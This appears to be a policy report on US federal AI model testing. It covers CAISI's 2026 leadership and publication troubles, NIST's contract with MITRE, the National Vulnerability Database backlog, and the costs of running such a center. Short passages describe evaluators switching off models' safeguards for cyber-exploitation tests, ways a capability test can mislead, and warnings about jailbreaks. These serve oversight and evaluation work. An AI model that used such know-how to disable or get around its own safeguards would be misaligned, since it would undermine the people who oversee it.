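
The unit can also work fast. It published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on July 23, 2026, one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. The testers asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in software that Chrome uses to run web pages. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target. The best American models did this on an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 on none, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For this comparison the testers switched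 off safeguards on the American models, which would have been difficult without the developers' help.

The reports show that the government can do competent AI testing with its own employees, though an FFRDC with the same access could presumably have done equally good work. It is much less clear after 2026 whether those employees can keep working steadily and tell the public what they find.

### What went wrong in 2026

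In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but replaced Burns with Chris Fall within days. The department said officials picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

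If the Post is right, the episode is bad for the CAISI+ plan. Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at the few companies that build them. Special hiring powers will do little to help an office that cannot hire these people because the White House dislikes their former employer.

Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That makes the departure look less like a crisis, but it also means that the department had not found a lasting director in April. The department expected to name one within weeks of Fall's departure, but in November CAISI still had no permanent head, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was running it along with the rest of the institute. Fall had spent three years as a vice president of MITRE before joining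 the Commerce Department, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Others see MITRE, a contractor, as the alternative to the government's own testing office.

In June, between the two directors' departures, officials told the unit to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the president's new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of what a model can do to a computer network might help an attacker choose a tool, but the government could have held back the dangerous details and published the rest.

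The unit still published some work during the pause. Besides the Kimi K3 assessment, it released a report in July on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar in overall ability to an American model from the previous December. Under its new name, CAISSI, the unit has also published draft guidance on how to measure the "uplift" that AI gives people, with comments open until February 2027, according to NIST. The Associated Press therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. It seems more accurate to say that the unit still publishes methods, and reported on some Chinese models after the order, but tells Americans little about the leading American models.

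Even the reports on Chinese models may now cover less. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick in August that the unit had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship. In the 2025 report, DeepSeek's models had repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American models. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan called for the unit to study the subject and publish its results as appropriate. He also asked why the unit had removed documents about its agreements with developers.

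By then a Republican, Senator Ted Budd, had made a similar request. In June he asked the White House to let the unit keep working alongside the National Security Agency and publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. A real advantage of a federal office is that members of Congress can put such questions to the agency directly, and it cannot deflect them to a contractor. That advantage had little practical value in this case, since in November the Associated Press still described the reports as halted.

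Budd addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and copied in Lutnick. Kratsios and Cairncross were sensible people to ask, because Lutnick had invited them to help manage the unit about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information on October 12. The administration now planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with Commerce.

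In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the unit's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might soften or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and perhaps more money.

Both are plausible, and the CAISI+ memo reflects the second hope, since it called for the head of the testing unit to be someone the president listens to. But the memo would have set out that relationship in law, with reports to Congress and outside reviews to show whether politics had affected the science. An informal arrangement has none of these protections, so it may give the White House more influence over the testers without giving the testers a right to be heard.

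### Would a contractor have fared any better?

Supporters of a federal office can reply that politicians caused these troubles by failing to appoint a lasting director, providing too little money and keeping results from the public. Having federal employees do the tests caused none of them, and a contractor working for the same Commerce Department would have depended on the same politicians.

Britain's experience gives this reply some support. Its AISI is also a government office, with about eight times CAISI's budget, and it publishes results from its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, so closeness to a head of government need not stop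 testers from doing good work. CAISI may have reported flaws privately or spent its time on classified problems. Still, the most likely explanation for much of the difference is that Britain gave its office more money and steadier support.

The reply is strongest on funding. An FFRDC sponsored by Commerce would depend on whatever money Congress and the department chose to give it. The unit's annual budget was $10 million in mid-2025 and still $10 million in November 2026, although it had taken on three more developers in between. If the government would not pay for a slightly larger federal office, it might not pay for an outside laboratory either.

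The case for government staff is fairly strong on publication, because Commerce could withhold a contractor's reports much as it withheld its own staff's. However, a nonprofit with a reputation to protect might object more loudly than a civil servant can.

The case for testing AI with government staff is weakest on leadership. The operator of an FFRDC hires its managers and can keep them in place when officials at the sponsoring agency change. The White House could not simply have moved three of MITRE's senior staff into its own offices. An unhappy sponsor could press the operator to replace someone, or stop ordering work, but this would take longer than dismissing an official in the first week. That difference might matter as much as salary to a researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job.

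Congress could give a federal office some of the same stability. The CAISI+ memo noted in 2025 that members of both parties had introduced bills to establish CAISI in law. In January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte was planning another, the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). A good law could give the office its own budget line and require it to publish, though it could not guarantee that a president would appoint a capable director or listen to one.

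Even with an FFRDC, the government would need such a director to judge the center's work. Someone in the federal office would have to decide which models the contractor should test, tell it when its methods were poor, and take urgent findings to the White House. In November 2026, the person responsible for those decisions was an acting head who had to run all of NIST.

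## How NIST directs MITRE's staff

NIST directs MITRE mainly by choosing what work to buy. Their contract sets the general terms and a spending limit, and NIST issues a separate task order for each job after negotiating its scope and cost. An AI center could work the same way if someone at NIST knew enough about AI to decide what to order and judge the results.

### One contract and many orders

The contract is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, so MITRE can receive orders without bidding again, but NIST decides how much to order. The limit is $5 billion over 25 years, but NIST had committed only about 5 percent of that by March 2025, according to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records. The center is therefore far smaller than the limit suggests. In December 2013, NIST proposed a limit of $400 million for the first five years. NIST's *Presolicitation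 Notice* (2014) gave $2 billion for all 25 years, which is the same annual rate. By April, when NIST (2014) formally asked for proposals, the limit had grown to $5 billion. The high limit lets NIST enlarge the center without holding another competition, but it does not entitle MITRE to the money.

Three organizations bid for the contract in 2014, and MITRE has not had to compete for an order under it since. One member of the public had warned that a new FFRDC would expose NIST to high costs. NIST replied in *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2014) that it would negotiate the cost and terms of every order before work began.

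That gives NIST real control, though less than competition would. If MITRE proposes ten engineers for a job and NIST thinks six would do, NIST can insist on six, drop the job or buy the work through another contract. It can't invite another firm to bid for the same order. NIST could also let the contract end at the next five-year renewal, but it would then have to repeat the slow process of choosing an operator.

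NIST (2014) announced the first three orders along with the contract. Two were two-year engineering orders, under which MITRE would develop security designs for particular industries for up to $6.1 million and "building blocks" for use across industries for up to $5.5 million. The third, for operations management and facilities planning, lasted five years and had a ceiling of $17.6 million. The annual ceiling was therefore higher for engineering, at about $5.8 million, than for operations, at about $3.5 million.

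Later orders have often been shorter. One for managing the NCCoE's building ran for one year from September 2024, with an initial value of $3.4 million and a ceiling of $5.2 million, according to Govly's *Support Services Contract for NCCOE Facilities Management Awarded to MITRE*. Short orders give NIST frequent chances to change its plans. They would be less attractive to an AI researcher considering leaving a secure job, because the operator could not be sure of having work for that person in two years. MITRE can reduce this problem by moving people among its six centers, but a new organization with only one center could not.

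Other agencies, state and city governments, and nonprofits can also use the center, but they have to go through NIST. NCCoE's *Work for Others* sets out the procedure. The customer describes what it needs, and NIST officials check that the job is feasible and fits the center's mission. If they approve, the customer prepares an agreement with NIST. NIST's acquisition division then asks MITRE for a proposal, negotiates with it and awards the order. The US Space Force has bought cybersecurity support under the contract, according to HigherGov.

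An AI center could copy this procedure too. For example, the Department of Homeland Security could pay Commerce's center to test a model the department planned to use. The outside money would help a small center survive, but the extra work would compete with Commerce's own work for the center's few testers, so Commerce would need to be willing to refuse some requests.

### What MITRE earns from an order

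NIST's draft contract allowed several kinds of pricing, including a fixed price for the whole job. The first operations order and a 2025 AI order both used "cost plus fixed fee" pricing, in which the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee that the two sides agree on at the start.

Suppose NIST and MITRE expect a job to cost $1 million and agree on a fee of $50,000. If the job costs $900,000, NIST pays $950,000. If it costs $1.1 million and NIST agrees to cover the overrun, NIST pays $1.15 million. MITRE earns $50,000 in both cases.

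The operator therefore earns no extra fee by running up costs, but it doesn't gain much by saving money. Its strongest financial motive is probably to get the next order, which encourages it to do good work and to avoid annoying the officials who place the orders. MITRE has no shareholders to reward, but a nonprofit can stretch out a job to keep its staff employed as easily as a company can.

Cost-plus pricing suits AI testing better than a fixed price because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a way around a model's safeguards. A fixed price would give the contractor a reason to stop looking once it had enough for a respectable report. If its costs were covered, it could follow up a strange result. The drawback is that NIST would have to judge whether the extra weeks were worth paying for.

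Outsiders can't easily judge from the public figures whether NIST got good value. The first operations order ended in 2019 at $18.6 million, about $1 million above the ceiling that NIST had first announced. HigherGov lists the equivalent of about 8 full-time workers on it in 2016, 5 in 2017 and 12 in 2019. The average bill for an hour of work in those years was $277, $343 and $142. Wages don't vary that much, so the bills presumably included other expenses, which makes the hourly averages a poor measure of value.

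### Who can give a MITRE engineer instructions

Federal staff lead the NCCoE's projects, and MITRE's staff support them. In its 2014 request for proposals, NIST said the center would help carry out "the research and engineering agenda set by NIST".

Within NIST, technical staff and procurement staff have different jobs. In January 2014, NIST held an information day for possible bidders (NIST, 2014). The NCCoE's deputy director described its projects, one of its program managers explained the work that NIST wanted to order, and a contract specialist from the acquisition division presented the draft request for proposals. Orders still work in roughly this way, with the program's staff deciding what they need and a contracting officer committing the government's money.

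The contracting officer is the official who can sign an order or change its price and terms. An NCCoE project leader who wants MITRE to do something outside an order's scope has to ask the contracting officer to amend it. If the leader simply told MITRE to go ahead, MITRE might never get paid for the work.

Officials also may not treat a contractor's employees as government employees. The government normally has to hire its staff through the civil service, and an agency that directly supervised a contractor's employees would be getting around that requirement.

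NIST and MITRE do not appear to have published their sponsoring agreement, so it is harder to find out how they apply these rules. NIST (2014) answered bidders' questions about the draft request in an attachment to a procurement notice, but the link to the draft in NIST's announcement no longer works. The best public guide is NIST's *Solicitation Offer and Award*, a 2017 request for proposals for a different set of cybersecurity contracts. Some of its clauses are standard Commerce Department clauses, so MITRE's contract probably contains similar language, although an FFRDC's terms could differ.

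Under the 2017 terms, the contracting officer appoints a representative to handle technical questions. The representative inspects the finished work and accepts or rejects it, but can't change the price. The contractor reports its progress every month and needs the contracting officer's consent to replace key staff. The contractor's own supervisors assign the daily work. If an official gives orders directly to an employee, the contractor must tell the contracting officer. Employees must identify themselves as contractors and may not speak for the government.

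A NIST project leader can work beside a MITRE engineer, explain what a design has to do and point out when it falls short, but can't move the engineer to another project or decide on a pay raise. These limits cause little trouble when a project lasts for years, but they could be a nuisance in AI testing, where a developer may offer access to a new model with a week's notice.

NIST could avoid most of the delay by writing broad orders. If an order covered tests of up to 20 models of NIST's choice, an official could name the next model in an email to the center's manager. If the order listed the models by name, the contracting officer would have to amend it whenever a company released a new one.

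Restrictions on publication are a more serious problem. The 2017 terms let the contracting officer or the officer's representative designate information as confidential, even if the contractor developed it, and the contractor then needs written approval to disclose it. If Commerce put this clause in an AI center's contract, one official could keep a test report from the public. People who want an outside laboratory because its researchers could publish should therefore ask for the sponsoring agreement to include that right, since nonprofit status will not provide it.

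### The zero trust project from start to finish

The zero trust project illustrates how the work is divided. Many companies used to trust anyone already inside their internal network, so a thief with one stolen password could move freely through it. In a zero trust architecture, software called a policy engine evaluates each request for data based on who is asking, whether that person's laptop is secure and how sensitive the data is. Another program then opens or blocks the connection. The checks continue while the person is connected.

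NIST set out the principles of zero trust in SP 800-207, but many organizations didn't know how to apply them with products they could buy. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Kerman, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the NCCoE build examples. Three of its five authors worked for NIST and two for MITRE. The NCCoE asked the public to comment on the paper's description of the problem, and extended the deadline by a month to May 2020.

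MITRE's staff therefore helped define a project that MITRE would later work on. That is sensible, since the engineers who will build something often know best what is feasible, but it gives a contractor some influence over its own future work. The three NIST co-authors and the public comments were a reasonable check on this kind of project. A contractor running an AI center would have more influence, because few outsiders could judge whether the test it preferred was the one the government needed most.

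NIST then recruited vendors through an October 2020 notice in the Federal Register (2020) that invited any interested organization to take part. According to NCCoE's *Call for Collaborators*, the project team reviewed companies' letters of interest, and the companies it chose were expected to join regular calls and help build and document the demonstration. When the NCCoE announced its choices, acting director Natalia Martin called the response overwhelming.

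Eventually 24 companies took part, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Google Cloud. Each signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Under a CRADA, a company lends products and staff to a federal laboratory's project. MITRE's engineers worked with the products, but the vendors' legal relationship was with the government.

The team started with a bare laboratory and installed the software an ordinary company would have. The first designs relied on identity-checking products and protected only data kept on the premises. Later designs covered cloud services and used more elaborate ways of dividing a network. The team ended up with 19 working examples. When vendors offered products that did the same thing, the team tried to show something from each vendor or asked them to work out a solution. NIST could not reasonably use that second approach with AI developers,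 because they would be deciding among themselves whose model was more dangerous.

Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) do not explain in the finished guide who built which examples, and they write "we" throughout. The list of authors includes five people from NIST, ten from MITRE, two consultants and dozens of vendor employees. MITRE's staff and the vendors probably did most of the hands-on work, but authorship is a poor measure of hours worked.

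NIST published the guide in its own SP 1800 series. According to NIST (2024), it released five drafts from August 2022 to December 2024. It released the final version in June 2025, more than five years after the project description. MITRE's employees are named on the cover, but the guide carries NIST's name and a statement that the NCCoE does not endorse or certify the products.

NIST therefore kept control of the decisions outsiders would notice, such as which companies joined and what the government published. In an AI center on this model, NIST would make the agreements with developers, and the center's staff would test models under those agreements. That should reassure a developer that wants a federal official to be responsible for its secrets, but the center could not make its own deals with developers or decide for itself whether to publish its findings.

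### Why NIST needs its own experts

The task orders depend on the government having its own expertise, as FAR 35.017-2 requires. An official needs technical knowledge to write a useful order, judge whether the proposed hours are reasonable, and evaluate the results.

NIST had such people for the zero trust project. Alper Kerman, Oliver Borchert and Scott Rose helped write the project description in 2020, and all three were still listed as authors in 2025. They also had an advantage that AI testers often lack, because a bad design tends to cause failures that everyone in the laboratory can recognize, such as software letting an unauthorized person read the payroll.

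A bad test of an AI model can look like a good one. Suppose a center gives a model 50 chances to break into a company's network and reports that it failed every time. The model may be harmless, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or used a version whose safeguards made it refuse to try. A success can also mislead if the solution was in the model's training data. A contracting officer could confirm that the report arrived on time and within budget without knowing which of these things had happened.

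An expert in the government could read the logs, ask for another run with better tools, or make a few attempts without the center's help. The expert would also need to know the subject, because someone who can judge a hacking test well may not be able to judge whether a model's advice would help a novice grow a pathogen. Even the small prototype that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would need several federal specialists to oversee it.

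Those specialists could be hard to keep. An AI laboratory with better pay would recruit from the same small group of people as CAISSI, and its first good hires might well be CAISSI's own testers. That would strengthen the laboratory but leave Commerce with fewer people who could catch its mistakes. Commerce could reduce this risk by raising pay at CAISSI at the same time, or by having staff spend a year or two in each place.

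### What went wrong with the National Vulnerability Database

NIST has badly managed the technical contractors who work on the National Vulnerability Database, its public catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. For each flaw, contract analysts add details such as a severity score and a list of the affected products, which security programs use to find out what needs fixing. In February 2024 the analysts' contract lapsed and the work almost stopped, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

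NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the renewal, because the contract was open only to small businesses and a larger company had bought the contractor in January 2021. But they had no replacement until May 2024, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspectors calculated that the analysts would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month to meet that deadline, but the analysts never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, NIST had the analysts spend some of their time on other tasks, such as answering emails. The broad orders that make it easy to move people to urgent work also make this kind of diversion easy.

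The database was also short of money. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, and then stopped. The inspectors say the responsible division chief was unwilling to ask for more. NIST's lawyers dispute this, saying the division did ask and received one-time payments of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. They also point out that reports of new flaws rose by 263 percent from 2020 to 2025.

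NIST knew it had to replace a contractor but failed to do so in the next 19 months. NIST has a fair point about the workload, and the inspectors may have been too hard on the division chief, but neither explains that failure. NIST accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations, including one to write a strategic plan for the database, which had never had one.

This failure has no apparent link to the NCF. The earlier contractor was the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls Industries, according to Axios' *Federal agency taps new contractor help with bug backlog* (2024). Huntington Ingalls probably worked under the contracts that NIST advertised in 2017, since NIST listed analysis for the database as the first planned order. Its replacement, Analygence, won its order under a newer set of small-business contracts, according to NIST's *Cybersecurity Analysis and Email Support Task Order* (2024).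 The inspectors mention MITRE only because it maintains, for CISA, the separate list of flaws from which the database takes its entries.

The lapse is therefore evidence against NIST as a sponsor, not against MITRE. The database and the NCCoE both belong to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. If the laboratory's managers could let such an important contract run out, they could also neglect an AI center.

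An FFRDC would have avoided the immediate cause of the trouble. MITRE's contract is not reserved for small businesses and runs until 2029, so NIST could have placed a new order without a competition. NIST would still have needed the money CISA stopped paying. It would also have depended even more on one supplier, because only MITRE can receive orders under the NCF contract, while three companies held the contracts NIST used to replace its analysts.

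NIST has since used those small-business contracts for AI. In September 2025 it gave Analygence a one-year order worth up to $2.1 million to develop tasks for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models, after receiving two bids, according to HigherGov. So NIST can buy a set of tests without an FFRDC. The better reasons to have one are that it can keep a team together for many years and that companies may trust it with their secrets.

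The database also shows how agencies can duplicate work when they don't coordinate. In May 2024, CISA began adding its own details to reports of flaws. Over the next 20 months, it and NIST duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, using the same contractor. The inspectors estimated that NIST wasted about $200,000. The NSA, CAISI and a new laboratory could easily duplicate each other's tests of AI models in the same way. Some duplication would be useful, but only if the teams compared their results, so that one could catch another's mistakes.

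Such mistakes are likely even with a published method. The inspectors had two of their own specialists separately assess each of 69 flaws using the industry's standard scoring system. The two assessments were identical for only 8 flaws. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks their scores. Most tests of AI models leave more to the tester's judgment than this scoring system does, so an AI center would need at least as much checking.

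NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for the database's analysis and apparently had nobody ready to take over when the contract ended. CAISSI could avoid this by continuing to run some evaluations itself even if Commerce set up a laboratory. Its staff would then stay skilled enough at testing to judge the laboratory's work and could handle the most urgent models during a gap between orders.

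## What the arrangement has delivered since 2014

For about $22 million a year, MITRE's staff have helped NIST publish a steady supply of cybersecurity guides and have done some work for other agencies. It is much harder to tell whether the guides have made anyone's computers safer. Companies may not have changed their practices in response, so the number of guides published is not enough to judge whether NIST spent the money well.

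### The practice guides

By mid-2026 NIST's SP 1800 series had 37 practice guides, 32 final and five in draft, according to zer0-kr's *SP 1800 시리즈*, an unofficial Korean list drawn from NIST's catalogue. Six are about protecting data, mostly from theft and ransomware. Five are about health care and five about energy and industrial equipment. Others cover mobile phones, 5G networks, hotel management systems and keeping software up to date.

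The NCCoE has published about three guides a year since MITRE arrived. MITRE can't take credit for all of them, because the center already had projects under way in January 2014, eight months before NIST awarded it the contract, and some of the early guides probably began as those projects. The series numbers run to 43 with six gaps, so NIST may have dropped a few guides or not yet released them.

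The guides come out irregularly. NIST published the final zero trust guide in June 2025. In September it released a final guide for companies that need to inspect encrypted traffic on their own networks, and in November it released one on connecting smart devices to a network securely. In the three months to November 19, 2026, NIST listed 25 new cybersecurity publications, and the only practice guide among them was a draft for banks on digital driver's licenses. The NCCoE also publishes white papers and project descriptions outside the series, so the number of guides understates its output.

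A guide normally has three volumes. Volume A is a summary for executives. Volume B explains the approach, the architecture of the example design and the security it provides, and Volume C gives engineers step-by-step instructions for building it. According to NIST, a guide can also match the design's features to the general security goals in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a company can see which ones the design would help it meet.

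SP 1800-8, one of the health care guides, covers wireless infusion pumps, which deliver medicine into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. The wireless connection saves staff from updating each pump by hand, but an intruder on the hospital's network might tamper with a dose or use a badly protected pump to reach patients' records. A hospital has to protect the network around the pump, for example by letting the pump communicate only with the server that manages it, because installing antivirus software or otherwise changing a medical device could make it unsafe.

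In energy, SP 1800-7 covers "situational awareness" for electric utilities, which means knowing what is happening across the whole company at once. A utility may have separate teams watching its office computers, the equipment that controls the power supply, and the doors of its substations. If someone forces a substation door at night and an unfamiliar laptop connects to the control equipment ten minutes later, two teams each see one minor alert, and only someone who sees both will recognize an attack.

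SP 1800-15 covers smart devices in homes and small businesses. It uses Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), a standard under which a device's maker lists the connections the device needs. A thermostat, for example, may need to contact only its maker's server. The router reads the list and blocks everything else, so a criminal who took over the thermostat could not use it to attack a bank's website. Home users need little technical skill, but the scheme works only if the thermostat's maker writes the list and the router's maker builds in support for it. NIST can show both companies how to do this but cannot require it.

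Engineers on projects like these know roughly what the finished system should do before they begin, whereas AI testers often have to test a new model to find out what it can do. The guides are therefore better evidence of NIST and MITRE's ability to run a long engineering project with outside companies than of their ability to discover an unexpected danger.

### Work beyond the guides

A count of guides leaves out some of the center's work. MITRE's *Securing Systems for an Interconnected World* describes a repeatable method for assessing the security of home devices and a report on limiting attacks in which criminals use such devices to flood a website with traffic. The center also helps organizations apply NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, and it has done some work on AI.

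According to MITRE, the center also leads the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Space ISAC), of which MITRE is a founding member. Industries form ISACs so that companies can warn one another about attacks. In March 2025 the Space ISAC was setting up a laboratory to study flaws in space systems, and it planned an unclassified website where companies could compare attackers' methods and the defenses that had worked.

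This may be a better precedent for AI than the practice guides are, because it asks competitors to share information that could embarrass them. An AI developer that found a new jailbreak could use a similar body to warn its rivals before criminals discovered that it worked on the rivals' models too. But MITRE described the laboratory and the website as plans, and it did not explain how the center's staff and the member companies divided the work. This evidence is not enough to credit the center with a working system.

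Other agencies, including the US Space Force and CISA, have also bought work through NIST's contract. In September 2025 CISA paid $8.2 million for a year of support for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard name. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770134* estimates that the order pays for the equivalent of 43 full-time workers. The order is worth more than a quarter of the center's total spending in fiscal year 2025.

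The CVE list is very useful because it lets a software company and its customers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. But MITRE started it in 1999, 15 years before NIST hired MITRE to run the NCF. The order shows that the contract is a convenient way for the government to pay MITRE, which isn't quite an achievement of the center.

It also shows how easily an FFRDC's work can expand. Maintaining a list of flaws fits a cybersecurity center's mission well enough, but has little to do with helping businesses build secure systems from commercial products.

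### What the center has cost

NIST had committed $229.2 million under the contract by March 2025, about 5 percent of the $5 billion ceiling, according to HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010*. That averages about $22 million a year over ten and a half years. If NIST used every option in the orders it had placed by then, the total would reach $272.3 million. The CISA order and a $9.9 million order for an AI center have since added about $18 million.

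HigherGov is not an official source, so its total is worth comparing with another. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, asks every FFRDC each year how much it spent on research and development. NCSES lists the NCF as the NCCoE, but the figures cover only the FFRDC, not the NCCoE's federal staff. The amounts below come from NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026).

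| Fiscal year | Spending by the center (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 7.8 |
| 2016 | 13.1 |
| 2017 | 13.4 |
| 2018 | 19.6 |
| 2019 | 22.2 |
| 2020 | 23.6 |
| 2021 | 33.7 |
| 2022 | 28.0 |
| 2023 | 23.0 |
| 2024 | 23.6 |
| 2025 | 29.6 |

These add up to $237.5 million, or $21.6 million a year. The center had spent $207.9 million by the end of September 2024, and NIST had committed $229.2 million about five months later, so the two sources are roughly consistent. The center reported the same amount, to the nearest thousand dollars, in 2020 and 2024. That could be a coincidence or a copying error, but an error of a few million dollars in one year would hardly change the average.

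The center's annual spending did not reach $20 million until its fifth year, so the overall average understates what a mature center costs. The NCF's average since 2020, about $27 million a year, is a better guide. A new AI center would probably also start slowly, because it would have to recruit people before it could spend much.

Two NCSES surveys give very different figures for federal funding of the NCF in fiscal year 2024. Federal agencies reported committing $106.9 million to the center, including $83.6 million from the Defense Department (*Federal obligations for research and experimental development*). The center reported spending $23.6 million, none of it from Defense (*Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*).

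The Defense figure is very probably a mistake. It is more than a third of everything NIST had committed under the contract since 2014, yet the center's spending rose by only $6 million the following year. The agencies also reported that Defense gave $25.2 million to a small center that studies nuclear waste, but that center reported spending only $5 million in total, none of it from Defense. Someone probably assigned Defense money to the wrong centers. Without the Defense figure, the agencies' total for the NCF is $23.3 million, all from Commerce, which is very close to what the center reported.

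The share of the money spent on research is harder to determine. Of the about $170 million of the contract that HigherGov classifies by type of spending, it lists 15 percent under running and maintaining facilities, 8 percent under research and development contracts, and 71 percent under "other services", a broad label that could cover engineering or event planning. HigherGov splits the first operations order, which paid for project management and facilities planning, equally between facilities and other services. The 71 percent therefore includes a good deal of administration and can't all be counted as engineering.

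Nearly a fifth of the classified money came through NIST's Working Capital Fund, which NIST uses largely for work that others reimburse, so outside customers may have paid for a significant part of the center even before the CISA order. The center reported no money from the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security in 2024 or 2025, but it may count such money as NIST's because NIST places the orders.

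The NCF is tiny for an FFRDC. It accounted for less than a thousandth of the $31.8 billion that all FFRDCs spent on research and development in fiscal year 2025, and only two of the centers with published figures spent less. The Software Engineering Institute, which is closer in size to the full AI laboratory proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, spent $157 million. The NCF shows that a small FFRDC can survive for more than a decade, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a prototype.

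The NCF's work also differs from what the proposed laboratory would do. The NCF classified 98 percent of its 2025 spending as experimental development, which means using existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes, and the other 2 percent as applied research. It reported no basic research. The laboratory's supporters want it to combine quick evaluations with fundamental research on how to measure AI models. The NCF may have been right to leave fundamental research to others, but its record can't show whether a small NIST center would do that research well.

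### Why the cost per guide misleads

Dividing the $229.2 million by 37 guides gives about $6.2 million per guide, or $7.2 million if only the final guides are counted. Critics of an AI center could easily quote these figures, which sound high for a free document.

But the money also paid for the building, the home-device reports, outside customers' orders and everything else the center did. A better estimate would count only the engineering. The first two engineering orders had a combined ceiling of about $5.8 million a year. At that rate, three guides a year would cost a little under $2 million each. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which spending is counted, and $2 million is probably too low for later guides, since the center's total spending has nearly quadrupled since 2015.

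Both estimates also leave out much of the real cost. NIST pays its project leaders separately, and vendors lend their products and employees, as 24 companies did on the zero trust project. If NIST had bought that software and labor, the zero trust guide might have cost far more than $6 million. A simple guide probably cost much less, so the average is little help in deciding whether either was worth doing.

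An AI center would have the same problem if Commerce judged it by the cost of each evaluation. It could lower that cost most easily by running many quick tests on unimportant models, but the money would be wasted if nobody read the reports. A single test that kept a dangerous model from reaching the public without safeguards could justify years of spending.

### Whether anyone has used the designs

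NIST intends the guides to save companies the cost of doing their own research and building trial versions. A hospital that wants to protect its pumps, for example, could start from a tested design and skip several weeks of experiments. To know whether this happens, someone would have to ask hospitals whether they used the guide and what they would have done without it.

MITRE makes a stronger claim about home devices. According to its fact sheet, NIST included the center's report on assessing these devices in a resource that "inspired device manufacturers to implement security capabilities". If true, this is a real effect, since a manufacturer can protect thousands of customers who have never heard of NIST. But MITRE does not name a manufacturer or explain what any of them changed, and it has an interest in the center's reputation. One company's own account would make the claim much more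 convincing.

NIST's reviews of the center should be a better source. Procurement rules require a review before each renewal, and the contract has passed two renewal dates, in 2019 and 2024. After the second, a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, said the "successful comprehensive review process" underscored the country's need for the center, but MITRE gave no findings from the review in its announcement. The renewals suggest that NIST was reasonably satisfied, though it also had a strong reason to keep MITRE, because choosing a new operator would take a long time. NIST's officials were also reviewing an arrangement that they or their predecessors had set up.

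None of this is an independent evaluation. It suggests that NIST found MITRE's work good enough to keep buying, but it does not show whether the guides have prevented attacks, saved companies money or persuaded many of them to adopt the designs. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office could find out by picking a few guides, tracing the organizations that used them and asking what changed.

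Even then, it would be hard to know how much credit the center deserved. For example, NIST planned to move its own network to zero trust in fiscal year 2026, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). NIST may well have used its own guide, but it might have made the same change anyway, since security companies had been promoting zero trust for years. A fair evaluation would compare organizations that used the guide with similar ones that didn't, to see whether the users finished sooner, paid less or had fewer break-ins.

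One NCCoE project does involve something NIST can easily measure. NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency check the encryption in commercial products that the two governments buy. Laboratories test each product, and NIST's staff have traditionally then had to read hundreds of pages of documents about it. SP 1800-40, one of the five draft practice guides, covers the project's work on automating this program.

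The program's backlog fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The 30 most recent validations still took an average of 348 days each. Automation could take over some of the work, but David Hawes, the program's manager, suggested that this could be difficult with current staffing. CyberScoop does not mention the NCCoE, and the guide is still a draft, so the center may have had little to do with the improvement so far. But if the wait falls from months to days, as NIST hopes, the project will have a publicly verifiable result.

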